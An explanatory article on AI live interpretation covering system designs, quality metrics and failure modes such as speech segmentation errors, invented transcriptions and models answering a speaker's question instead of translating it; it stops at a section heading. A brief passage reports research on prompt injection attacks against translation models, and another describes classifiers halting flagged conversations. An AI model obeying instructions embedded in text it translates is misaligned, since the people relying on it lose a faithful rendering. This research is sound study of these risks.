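# Language models as live interpreters: failures of accuracy, tone and safety

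## What does a language model do when it interprets a live conversation?

An AI interpreter uses a language model, or other machine translation software, to translate a live conversation between people who share no language. One person speaks, and a few seconds later the other hears or reads the message in a language they understand. Doctors and patients, police officers and suspects, and companies and their customers now talk this way. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text and, in newer versions, recorded speech. It produces its output one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. When it translates, it predicts a sentence in the second language that fits the one it received in the first.

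Professionals distinguish interpreting from translating. The glossary in the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) defines interpreting as dealing with spoken or signed messages and translating as dealing with written ones. Engineers and the people who name products mostly ignore the distinction. Some scholars would not use the word "interpreting" for machines at all, because human interpreters also gauge people's reactions and ask the speaker questions. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple find that argument convincing for present systems in their survey *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025).

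Human interpreters work in two modes. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to stop before interpreting. The American Translators Association's *Consecutive vs Simultaneous Interpreting* gives medical appointments and legal proceedings as typical settings. Turns there tend to be short, though a consecutive interpreter may have to remember a ten-minute speech with the help of notes. In simultaneous interpreting, which the United Nations uses, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, usually with a microphone and headphones.

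The ear-voice span is the delay between the speaker's words and the simultaneous interpreter's. Sperber and colleagues cite averages of two to five seconds. If the span is very short, the interpreter has to translate before the meaning is clear, while a long span strains the interpreter's memory and leads to a rush to catch up. Software doesn't have this memory problem, but it still has to determine how much of a sentence to wait for. For example, a German patient who says "Ich nehme diese Tabletten nicht" (I don't take these tablets) puts the "not" at the end.

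Suppose a doctor who speaks only English tells a patient who speaks only Spanish, "Take one pill twice a day," and a phone on the desk plays "Tome una pastilla dos veces al día." English is the source language, Spanish is the target language, and the Spanish sentence is the rendition. When the patient replies that her last pills gave her a rash, Spanish becomes the source language, and the phone produces an English rendition for the doctor. The doctor and patient are monolingual parties, meaning that each understands only one of the two languages and so cannot check a rendition directly. The hospital is the deployer because it chose the system and its settings, such as which languages to offer and whether to show text on the screen.

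### Two ways to build an AI interpreter

The older design is the cascade, a chain of separate steps. Speech recognition turns the doctor's words into English text, a translation program turns the English text into Spanish text, and a speech synthesizer reads the Spanish aloud. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces this design back to a research system called JANUS and notes its lasting weakness, that a mistake in one step passes into the next. The parts are interchangeable. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) built one cascade from Whisper for speech recognition, the language model Gemma 3 for translation, and CosyVoice3 for speech synthesis. Companies still sell cascades, and Zoom (2026) describes the Voice Translator in its video meetings as these same three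 steps. The steps pass plain text to one another, which a deployer can display or save. But the text doesn't record tone of voice, so a transcript of "I'm fine" looks the same whether the patient said it cheerfully or in a strained voice.

A speech-to-speech model turns audio in one language directly into audio in another. Because there is no transcript in between, the output can keep some of how the person spoke. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* (June 2026) presents a model that keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. The model starts translating before the speaker has finished and stays a few seconds behind, much like a simultaneous interpreter, and it faces the same choice between waiting for context and keeping up. Zoom's cascade sometimes works more like a consecutive interpreter. Slator's *Zoom's In-House AI Live Speech Translation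 Goes Live* (2026) reports from the beta's documentation that during a long stretch of speech the translated audio may arrive only after the speaker pauses. A speech-to-speech model can also produce text alongside the speech, as the ones that Koudounas and colleagues tested do.

Koudounas and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two designs to date, testing 1,248 combinations of model and language across ten languages paired with English. Neither design was consistently better. The best and worst systems differed by only a few points on translation quality, but by more than 30% on how natural the voice sounded and how well it preserved the original speaker's. Most of the recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, and the systems didn't have to keep up with a live speaker, so we can learn little from the results about interruptions, mumbling or two people talking at once. But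 the results do suggest that a pleasant voice is poor evidence of an accurate translation, since systems that sound very different can translate about equally well.

### Why neither speaker notices an error

In the example of the doctor and the patient, suppose the phone had instead played "Tome dos pastillas una vez al día" (two pills, once a day). The patient would have heard correct, ordinary Spanish and had no reason to ask again. The doctor would have heard some Spanish of about the right length. Nobody in the room could have compared the English sentence with the Spanish one to catch the mistake.

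Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is whether the output is grammatical and natural in the target language, from adequacy, which is whether it keeps the meaning of the source. A listener can judge fluency from the rendition alone, but judging adequacy also requires understanding the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a perfectly fluent translation can leave things out, reverse a meaning or add something unsupported. The paper treats this as a particular problem with recent systems, including those that use language models, because their output is so fluent. Older machine translation often had broken grammar, which made it easier to notice that something was wrong.

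In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what people notice in written translations. They showed each of 452 visitors at Planet Word, a museum in Washington, D.C., four Spanish messages with English translations. The messages came from a fictional woman retracing her steps to find a lost item. Participants rated each translation and then picked which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages," which pointed toward a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

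Participants with strong Spanish detected every type of error. Those with some Spanish detected clumsy English but missed the changes of meaning. The 63 people with no Spanish detected nothing, not even the clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed when the researchers checked their materials, though with such a small group the statistics could have missed a weak ability to notice errors. Still, when an error changed the meaning enough to matter, people with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often. Xiao and colleagues also found that people who were not bilingual often relied on a translation without assuming that it was correct, because they had no way to assess it and nothing else to rely on.

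Speech probably makes this harder. The museum visitors could look for a familiar word in the Spanish text in front of them, whereas a spoken sentence is gone once the speaker has finished it. On-screen text may not help much. According to Google (2026), the captions in its video-call service, Meet, match the translated audio, so a listener who reads along still doesn't see the original words. Zoom has a slider that keeps the original voice audible under the translation, which lets a listener catch the speaker's tone but not the words. In a conversation, unlike on a page, the reply can hint at an error. If the patient's answer makes no sense, the doctor may suspect that the question was mistranslated, although the same system also translated the answer.

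### What human interpreters have to do

A doctor cannot check a human interpreter's Spanish either. Professional bodies and courts have dealt with this by putting duties on the interpreter, who is often the only person in the room able to notice an error. (Laws add their own tests of who counts as a qualified interpreter.)

NCIHC has 32 standards for health care interpreters. Under the first, the interpreter renders everything accurately and completely, "without adding, omitting, or substituting," even if a remark seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. The interpreter also keeps the speaker's tone and register (how formal or technical the language is). If the doctor uses a medical term, the interpreter doesn't replace it with a simpler one, but may ask the doctor to rephrase. Interpreters correct their own mistakes as soon as possible. If they don't understand something, they tell everyone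 present, for example by saying "I, the interpreter, did not understand." They keep what they learn confidential within the treating team, hold back their own opinions, avoid interpreting for relatives and close friends, and disclose the limits of their skill.

Federal court interpreters in the United States work under similar rules, reproduced in the *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. They become officers of the court for the length of the assignment. They too must preserve the speaker's level of language, correct any error they discover, protect confidential information and immediately report any reservation about their competence. The court rules are stricter in one respect, because court interpreters may not add explanations, while health care interpreters may point out a cultural misunderstanding or speak up if staff have overlooked a life-threatening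 allergy.

NCIHC is revising its rules for health care interpreters. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* explains that remote interpreting and new communication technology have raised questions that the original documents of 2004 and 2005 did not settle. The proposed text relies less on fixed rules and more on the interpreter's judgment of what will produce the best outcome in each encounter. The *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* still includes accuracy, completeness and confidentiality among its principles, but the council has not yet issued a final version.

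An AI interpreter has an obvious advantage in impartiality because it has no personal ties to either party. For confidentiality, the parties depend on the company's word. Google states that it does not store voice data from Meet's speech translation, and Zoom states that it stores no meeting audio. AI interpreters fall furthest short of these duties in handling doubt. A human interpreter can stop a speaker to ask what a word meant, warn listeners that "Speaker may have said 'revenue'," or decline to go on when the sound is too poor. Sperber and colleagues found in 2025 that speech translation systems had few such actions available to them, and argued that language models could make more of them possible. The 2026 launch posts for Google's and Zoom's systems describe speed, voices and languages, but mention no way for the system to ask a speaker to repeat something or to mark a rendition as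 uncertain. Launch posts are not complete specifications, but a deployer who needs these features should not assume that they exist.

### Products and the languages they cover

Several large companies released live speech translation in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), published on May 7, introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate, a model that developers can build into their own services. It accepts speech in more than 70 languages but produces it in only 13, so for most of those languages it works in one direction. A doctor could understand a patient who spoke one of them, but the model could not translate the doctor's answer back. It costs $0.034 a minute, or about $2 an hour. Deutsche Telekom is testing it for customer support. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that look for prohibited content, over live sessions and may halt a conversation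 that they flag, which is hard to reconcile with an interpreter's duty to repeat everything.

Google's coverage is wider in both directions. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate handles more than 70 languages and was added to the Google Translate phone app in June, so anyone with a phone and headphones can use it. Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, is testing it for calls between drivers and travelers. Grab's users make over 10 million voice calls a month, although Google does not say how many of them need translation. On October 22 Google extended speech translation in Meet to any combination of 63 languages, or nearly 2,000 pairs. The system detects the language automatically, even when a speaker switches partway through. People in a conference room with Google's meeting hardware can hear translations of remote speakers, but the system does not translate what people in the room say for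 anyone else, which could cause unexpected problems for a hospital or a court.

Zoom offers far fewer languages. Its Voice Translator entered beta in April, and Zoom announced it on July 22 with support for English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese. Portuguese, Arabic, German and Italian were among the languages due later in the year. Slator reports that Zoom cautioned during the beta that quality may vary with the language pair, the audio and the clarity of the speaker. The same caution surely applies to a list of 63 or 70 languages, since listing a language doesn't guarantee that the system handles it well.

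The newest of these systems is Aure v2, a speech-to-speech model that the German translation company DeepL (2026) launched on November 26, about two weeks after the first Aure. It supports English, German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, according to Faisal's *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet* (2026). DeepL says that in its internal tests, the new version had half the median delay of the old one and made 32% fewer translation errors than Gemini 3.5 Live Translate between English and Japanese. EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) reports that DeepL did not publish the delay in seconds, the size of its samples or what it counted as an error.

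## What counts as a faithful interpretation, and how is it measured?

A word-for-word interpretation can fail to convey what the speaker meant. A literal version of "Break a leg!" would puzzle or alarm the listener, while "Good luck!" changes every word but keeps the meaning. Sperber and colleagues take three goals for interpreters from Roderick Jones's textbook on conference interpreting: faithfulness to the original, clarity, and "ease of comfort" for the listener. Faithfulness concerns the speaker's meaning, clarity concerns wording and pronunciation, and comfort concerns delivery, such as a pleasant voice and no frantic catching up. These goals can conflict. Explaining an unfamiliar place name makes a speech clearer, but a long explanation distracts from the speaker's point.

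As a general rule, interpreters should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the target language. This lets them change "million" to "billion" if the speaker obviously misspoke, or tone down a rude remark that the speaker regretted at once. But they must leave deliberate rudeness, dishonesty and bad arguments as they are, so they have to judge from the situation what the speaker intended.

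Conference interpreting practices don't always suit a clinic or a court. Sperber and colleagues illustrate adapting to an audience by changing "Gene expression was upregulated" to "The activity of the gene was increased." The US standards for health care interpreters rule out such simplification. In court, correcting a witness's number could change the evidence.

*What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) draws on earlier surveys to show that asking users doesn't settle what counts as faithful either. At one philosophy conference, all the clients named fidelity to the original meaning as the most important criterion, but no two agreed on what it meant. People asked about interpreting in general tend to describe a neutral conduit, but when asked about the event they are attending, they want the interpreter to explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings. In a survey of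 legal professionals, only 6% saw interpreters as cultural experts, yet 47% wanted them to convey the meaning of culture-bound expressions.

### What COMET and MQM measure

Researchers usually score translations one sentence at a time. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained people mark each error and label its type and severity. Agrawal, Farajian and colleagues (2024), in *Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?*, give the formula for a version adapted to customer support:

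MQM = −(minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors)

A perfect sentence scores 0, and a sentence with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. The weights are a convention, and *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) counts a critical error as 25 instead of 10.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the human scorers with a model trained to predict people's quality ratings from the source sentence, the translation and a reference, which is a translation known to be correct. Nobody has a reference during a live conversation, so only versions that work without one, such as CometKiwi, could be used there. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation, and it could in principle warn the speakers about a bad translation.

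Agrawal and colleagues tested scores that use a reference translation and scores that don't on real support chats between English-speaking agents and customers who wrote in German, French or Portuguese. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the translations matched the ranking by professional linguists, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. COMET-22, which uses a reference, reached 0.63 for the agents' messages and 0.61 for the customers'. The best results without a reference were only 0.45 and 0.52. Giving the scoring program the preceding messages helped with short, ambiguous sentences, which are common in conversation.

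Evaluation programs have improved since then. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that in this year's shared evaluation task at WMT, a machine translation conference, all the evaluators built on large language models clearly outperformed COMET-22. However, the human judgments they are meant to match are inconsistent. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement on fine-grained errors, whether the annotators were people or models.

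A sentence can also score well despite one disastrously wrong word. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), automatic metrics overrate sentences in which only the key word is wrong, because almost everything else is right. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) studied the consequences by having language models play the negotiation game Diplomacy in two groups that used different languages and exchanged messages through translation software. The software turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times. Games with more of these reversals had more conflicts on the board (a correlation of 0.34), but the reversals were almost unrelated to the translation's score on a reference-free version of COMET (0.08).

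Tone is even harder to score. When Magdy and colleagues applied MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects, 60% of the 6,113 errors fell under one label, "mistranslation," which covered problems as different as the wrong dialect, a mishandled honorific and a request or warning that no longer worked as one. *BaatCheet* (2026) also found that automatic metrics don't fully capture the use of honorific pronouns in Indian-language dialogue.

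### Scoring the effect on a listener

Evaluators can instead judge whether each message would reach the listener. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) on simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. Two experts divided each text into about 25 key messages. They counted an error as major if it distorted or dropped a key message, and treated five minor errors as equal to one major error.

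On a prepared speech that Rishi Sunak read out as British prime minister, the best system made the equivalent of 7.0 major errors in each of two excerpts. It beat 22 of the 26 people on one excerpt and 21 on the other. On two excerpts from an unscripted interview, the same system made the equivalent of 14.4 and 17.4 major errors and beat only three and six people, respectively. A medical consultation is surely more like the interview than the speech, although the interpreters worked from recordings of both and nobody could answer them.

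Interpretations with similar error totals also contained different kinds of error. In one excerpt of the speech, the best system made nine small shifts of meaning and left out no minor details. The eight best humans averaged 2.4 shifts and 5.9 minor omissions, not counting items dropped from lists. Ding sees many of the human omissions as a way to protect the main message under time pressure. Dropping items for this reason is sensible in a speech full of rhetorical lists, but not when the list is of a patient's medications.

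### The KAIST study

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) built a conversation test from film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. They took the dialogue from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of subtitles, and favored lines with features that make literal translation risky, such as honorifics. After removing offensive content and personal information, they had 5,624 scenarios in 12 translation directions.

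For each scenario, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a description of the situation and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 16 on average. The questions form three layers:

- Literal meaning covers claims, names and quantities.
- Intent covers whether a request still works as a request, in the right tone and in natural language.
- Social fit covers politeness, honorifics and the relationship between the speakers.

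Ten interpreter setups then translated every line. Seven were language models, and three were dedicated translation systems: Google Translate, NLLB-200 and SeamlessM4T. Another model played the listener and replied to the rendition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the checklist. The score for one scenario, p, and the pass rate for a whole system are:

p = questions answered yes ÷ questions on the checklist

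pass rate = sum of p over all scenarios ÷ number of scenarios

Suppose a doctor tells an elderly Korean patient to take one pill twice a day, and the checklist has eight questions. Two are about literal meaning (the right medicine and the right dose), three about intent and three about social fit. A rendition with the correct dose, but in the casual speech that adults use with children, might pass both questions on literal meaning, two on intent and none on social fit, for a score of 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. A courteous rendition that changes the instruction to two pills once a day might fail only the dose question and score 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%. A system with these scores in a test of two scenarios would have a pass rate of 68.75%.

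The dangerous rendition scores higher than the rude one because every question counts equally. The real checklists also give literal meaning the least weight, with 18% of their questions covering it, compared with 38% for intent and 44% for social fit. Haznitrama and Oh weighted them this way because existing metrics already cover literal meaning. A hospital would therefore need a separate measure of dangerous errors.

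### Results by layer, language and conversation

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 89.8%, and Tiny Aya, the smallest of the language models, had 44.1%. All ten setups did worse on intent than on literal meaning, and worse still on social fit. The table shows average pass rates in percent across the ten setups, with each recurring type of question weighted equally.

| Layer | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
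|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | 69.9 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Intent | 56.8 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Social fit | 51.4 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 55.6 |

Scores also depend on the direction of translation. Systems scored 5.7 points above their own averages when translating into Bengali, but 10.6 points below when translating from it. Arabic showed the reverse, with scores 9.6 points below average when it was the target language and 3.6 above when it was the source. In a live conversation, a Bengali speaker could hear good translations throughout and have little reason to suspect that her own words were being translated badly.

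Haznitrama and Oh also tested some of the systems on six-turn conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash scored 92 to 94%, while NLLB-200 and Tiny Aya scored 45 to 47%. The two stronger models scored about 16 points higher than on single lines, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the conversation checklists were much shorter, with 5.5 questions per turn. In a small pilot that scored the same opening lines with both kinds of checklist, the conversation checklist gave scores 22 to 24 points higher. The gap between strong and weak systems is therefore more informative than the 92 to 94% itself. Letting Flash Lite see the earlier turns helped only a little, with statistically reliable gains of 1.3 to 2.4 points in three of the six language pairs.

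The checklists often disagreed with existing metrics. For each of four metrics, Haznitrama and Oh examined the quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's renditions that scored highest and the quarter that scored lowest. In the highest quarter, between 10.3 and 12.2% of renditions passed no more than 60% of their checklist questions. In the lowest, 62.0 to 69.6% passed at least 90%. In one example, an Indonesian speaker tells someone named Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean rendition scored 0.895 on CometKiwi, which put it in the top quarter, but it passed only 2 of 23 checklist questions because the judge found it too cold.

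### How much the brief matters

A deployer can give a language model a brief, meaning written instructions on how to interpret. Haznitrama and Oh tested four briefs on seven language models, using about 1,090 difficult scenarios. When told only to translate literally, the models averaged 36.4%. A description of the situation raised the average to 40.3%. It rose to 49.0% when the brief also specified the purpose, audience and register, and to 51.3% when the brief also included notes on the two languages and cultures.

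This comparison is biased toward the fuller briefs. The literal brief forbids the model to adapt its tone, but many checklist questions require it to. The model that wrote the checklists also had the cultural notes from the fullest brief, so those notes partly revealed what the judge would look for. The gains also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% with the literal brief to 75.2% with the fullest one, while Qwen3.5 Flash did slightly worse with the cultural notes than without them. In Arabic, the score was only 33.9% even with the fullest brief. Deployers should test a model with the brief they will use, in each language they will offer.

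### How far to trust the numbers

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the answers and was also one of the interpreters. Haznitrama and Oh compared its verdicts with those of other models and found no sign that it favored its own renditions. They also asked 11 native speakers of the target languages to check a sample, who agreed with the judge 75.4% of the time. The speakers didn't see the source text, so they could not always tell what a rendition should have kept.

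The native speakers were generally more lenient than the judge. Applying their answers to the whole dataset would raise scores by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, but by only 2 in Arabic. The corrections are largest for intent and social fit, so scores probably drop less from literal meaning to social fit than the table shows.

The test has several limits. Subtitles are scripted, many are translations from a third language, and the models may have seen them in training. Simulated listeners may not react as real ones would. The test used only text, so it didn't cover mishearing, interruptions or tone of voice. None of the 12 translation directions involved English. The filter removed insults and profanity, so the results are little evidence of how a system handles abuse. The three dedicated translation systems received no description of the situation, so it is unclear how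 much of their disadvantage comes from weaker translation. The mismatch with existing metrics is therefore more convincing than any single percentage from the test.

### When adapting to the listener becomes unfaithful

Some adaptation is unavoidable. Korean verb endings show the speaker's relationship to the listener, so an interpreter has to choose one even if the source language doesn't mark that relationship. In one of Haznitrama and Oh's examples, a superior's sarcastic question in Bengali became polite in Korean and no longer put pressure on the subordinate, so a ruder rendition would have been more faithful.

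In another example, an Indonesian rendition lost marks for keeping an executive's refusal blunt instead of presenting it as forced by circumstances. Under Jones's rule, if the executive meant to be blunt, the interpreter must keep the refusal blunt. The checklist rewards what is polite in the listener's culture as if it were what the speaker wanted to say, and a system tuned to such checklists could learn to make everyone sound nicer.

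Politeness can have practical benefits. In the Diplomacy games, translation from German often made the English more formal, turning messages like "Let's stick to the deal" into "It is in our mutual interest." Players in these games coordinated better than players who all used German, although Mohammed and colleagues found only a weak statistical link between coordination and formality. Even if formality did help, the players were responding to messages more courteous than the ones their partners wrote. A customer might welcome that in a refund dispute, but it would mislead a doctor who needs to know how angry or frightened a patient is.

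A reasonable rule is to adapt the wording where the target language requires it or the listener would otherwise not understand, but to keep the speaker's bluntness, hesitation and evasions. Any explanation should be recognizable as the interpreter's. Haznitrama and Oh's fullest brief instructs the model to put clarifications in brackets, which works on a screen. But if a speech synthesizer reads the text aloud, the listener can't hear the brackets and may take the explanation for the speaker's own words. The brief would also break the rules in a US federal court, where interpreters may not add explanations at all, even in visible brackets.

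## How do omissions, inventions and wrong meanings arise inside the system?

Suppose the doctor asks the Spanish-speaking patient how much codeine she took yesterday, and she answers, "Creo que no me tomé más de sesenta miligramos" (I don't think I took more than sixty milligrams). Her answer contains a hedge ("creo que"), a negation ("no") and a number ("sesenta"). A cascade can lose or change each of them at a different step, and the doctor may still hear a natural English sentence.

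### Cutting speech into pieces

The software first has to divide the incoming sound into pieces. One method is to cut wherever the speaker pauses. This can cause an error if a patient says "Creo que no me tomé más de sesenta miligramos" ("I don't think I took more than sixty milligrams") and hesitates after "no." The first piece, "Creo que no," is a complete sentence meaning "I don't think so." The second piece means "I took more than sixty milligrams." The software translates each piece correctly, but the doctor hears the opposite of what the patient said.

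Zhao (2026), in *The interpreter as developer*, reports a similar failure. Zhao, a conference interpreter, used language models to build a tool that shows live Chinese and English translations to the person interpreting. The first version cut speech at fixed time intervals and once turned a dependent clause into a full assertion. In a clinic, the same error could turn "if you have chest pain" into "you have chest pain." When the tool cut at pauses instead, a sensitive setting broke speech into fragments, while a looser one let two or three sentences run together. Zhao eventually made the tool wait for the end of a sentence or a time limit, whichever came first, but in a fast interview the speakers paused so rarely that pieces kept running up to the limit.

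Waiting for more of the sentence therefore improves the translation but delays it. A simultaneous system that doesn't wait for the German patient's final "nicht" may start saying "I take these tablets" and then have to correct itself. A spoken translation can't be erased once the listener has heard it, but text on a screen can be rewritten, and the five commercial systems that Ding tested did rewrite theirs while the speaker was still talking. Ding scored only the final version, so the results don't count anything a reader might have misunderstood in the meantime.

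The software also has to work out who is speaking, and in which language. Zhao's tool originally had a manual switch for the direction of translation, which was too slow when speakers alternated quickly. Zhao later replayed a broadcast interview through the tool and checked 194 occurrences of specialist terms. The tool captured 60% of those in the guest's accented English, but only 45% when the host mixed Chinese and English. These figures come from small models on one laptop, so commercial systems may do better. If a patient's husband talks over her when answering a question, a transcript without speaker labels can present his words as hers.

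### Misheard words and invented sentences

The next stage is speech recognition. "Sesenta" (sixty) and "setenta" (seventy) differ by one consonant, so a cough or a poor microphone could change the patient's dose. Some recognition errors are easy to spot. In the interview that Zhao replayed, the tool transcribed "proton" and "photon" correctly in 11 of 13 cases and wrote "pluton" in the other two. But "setenta" is as plausible as "sesenta," so the mistake would not be apparent from the transcript.

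Speech recognition accuracy varies greatly with the recording. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, and measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The large-v3 version had an error rate of 3.5% on English read aloud from books, 31.8% on real Malaysian speech and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. Anyone deploying the model who sees only the first figure will underestimate the errors in a busy emergency department.

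Deployers can give some recognition models a list of names and terms to expect, but the model can then write a listed term in place of what the speaker said. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (2026) gives an example in which the speaker said "Texas" and the model wrote "Nexus," the name of a confidential project in its instructions. A hospital's list of drug names could presumably cause the same kind of substitution.

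Recognition models also write sentences when nobody is speaking. Part of Whisper is a language model that writes text to fit the sound, and it still tends to produce likely text when the sound contains little or no speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips of speech through Whisper, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences, and these inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses. Of the inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned.

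Newer tests use recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognition models wrote text for 25.2% to 35.5% of noise clips chosen for the test. These rates are far higher than 1% because every clip contains the conditions that cause the error, but consultations also contain silences, such as when a doctor reads a chart or examines a patient. An AI interpreter that translated an invented sentence would attribute it to someone in the room.

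Training the model on silence and noise can reduce inventions, but it can also teach the model to leave out real speech. One version of Whisper adapted for Malay wrote words for 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got around this by adding recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without speech, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

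The later steps of a cascade can't easily detect an invented sentence, because it reaches them as ordinary text. The recognition model's internal activity often contains signs of the invention, but a cascade that passes on only the transcript discards them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper's internal activity differs when it hallucinates. Adjusting that activity reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on recordings without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%.

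### Lost context, negations and hedges

Even a perfect transcript can leave the translation program without information it needs. In Spanish, "No las tomó" can mean that he, she or you didn't take them, and English requires a choice. If the doctor has just asked about the patient's son, a human interpreter knows to say "he." A program that translates each utterance separately can only guess. English also leaves out distinctions that other languages require. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), a model asked to translate "I am glad that you agree" into French without further information wrote "content(e)" to cover both a male and a female speaker. That works in writing, but the two forms sound different, so a speech synthesizer has to pick one.

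Giving a model more text doesn't always improve its translation. Merx and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 for how well they suited their purpose and audience. A mid-sized model averaged 74.2 when it translated sentences alone, 71.8 when it also had the surrounding paragraph, and 85.4 when it had explicit instructions about the situation instead of the paragraph. The scores don't measure pronouns separately. But together with the small gains from earlier turns in Haznitrama and Oh's conversations, they suggest that a short description of who is speaking to whom may be more useful than a long transcript.

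Negations, numbers and hedges are vulnerable because they take up so few words. If the translation program turns the patient's answer into "I didn't take more than sixty milligrams," the sentence keeps most of its meaning but loses her doubt. A doctor who had heard "I don't think" might have asked to see the packet.

Ding found that machines often carried hesitations and false starts over into Chinese, especially in the unscripted interview, and counted this as a weakness in language quality. Conference audiences would probably agree, but a doctor or a judge may need to know that a speaker hesitated, and a deployer who asks for cleaner output may lose that information. Ding also found that even the best systems were more prone than people to lose track of the discussion.

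### Answering, obeying or copying instead of translating

Developers train general language models to answer questions and follow instructions, so an AI interpreter that uses one has to add an instruction to translate. The model receives this instruction and the speaker's words as parts of one input, and it may treat the speaker's words as a request addressed to it. For example, a patient might ask in Spanish whether she can drink alcohol with her tablets. If the model answers "You should avoid alcohol" in English instead of translating her question, the doctor may think that the patient already knows the rule.

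The way these models produce text makes the problem worse. Older translation programs have a dedicated mechanism that links each word of the output to the source sentence. Most language models instead process the source and their own output so far as one continuous text. In *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry." The model produced "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The researchers measured what influenced each word and found that the model had relied heavily on its own first word, "Sorry," and too little on the Chinese.

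One of their remedies changes how the model chooses each word:

score = log p(word | source, output so far) − α × log p(word | output so far)

The first term is high if the word is likely given both the source and the output so far. The second is high if the word would be likely even without the source, and α sets how strongly to penalize this. After "Sorry," the words "I'm just an AI" are likely whatever the Chinese source is, so their score falls. Zhang and colleagues tested this method and two others on 100 sentences that were especially likely to cause hallucinations, and each method cut the hallucination rate by a factor of at least 2.5.

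Larger and newer models fail this way much less often. Merx and colleagues counted how often three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 used the wrong language or didn't translate at all. When simply asked to translate from English, the smallest version failed on 2.4 to 7.5% of sentences, depending on the target language. With added instructions about tone and audience, the range rose to 4.8 to 45.5%. The worst case was Javanese, for which the model often wrote Indonesian instead. The two larger versions failed on less than 0.6% of sentences with or without the added instructions. Detailed instructions can therefore improve a large model's translations but cause a small one to fail more often, which matters for deployers who want a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop for privacy.

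Small models that fail to start translating are often still able to translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), a small Gemma 2 model sometimes replied to the source text, elaborated on it or continued it instead of translating it. Strengthening a single pattern in the model's internal activity made it translate. Merx and colleagues got a similar result by training their smallest model on translations from their largest, which cut the smallest model's failures in Javanese from 45.5% to 4.0%.

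A speaker can also try to make the model abandon its task. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) found, in tests with English and several other languages, that commercial online translators and language models trained specifically for translation resisted such attempts better than general-purpose models did. These systems translated text, and most are now out of date. There is less evidence about speech. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a large comparison of speech translation systems, left out safety because no public test data existed for it.

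A simpler failure is copying the source instead of translating it. When people nearby were chatting in Chinese while the speaker used English, Zhao's tool sometimes repeated the English. A coding assistant proposed deleting any output in the wrong alphabet, but this would also have deleted abbreviations that the interpreter needed. Zhao instead told the model never to reproduce the source sentence and made the tool discard any translation that overlapped with the source by at least 85%.

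### How often language models invent content

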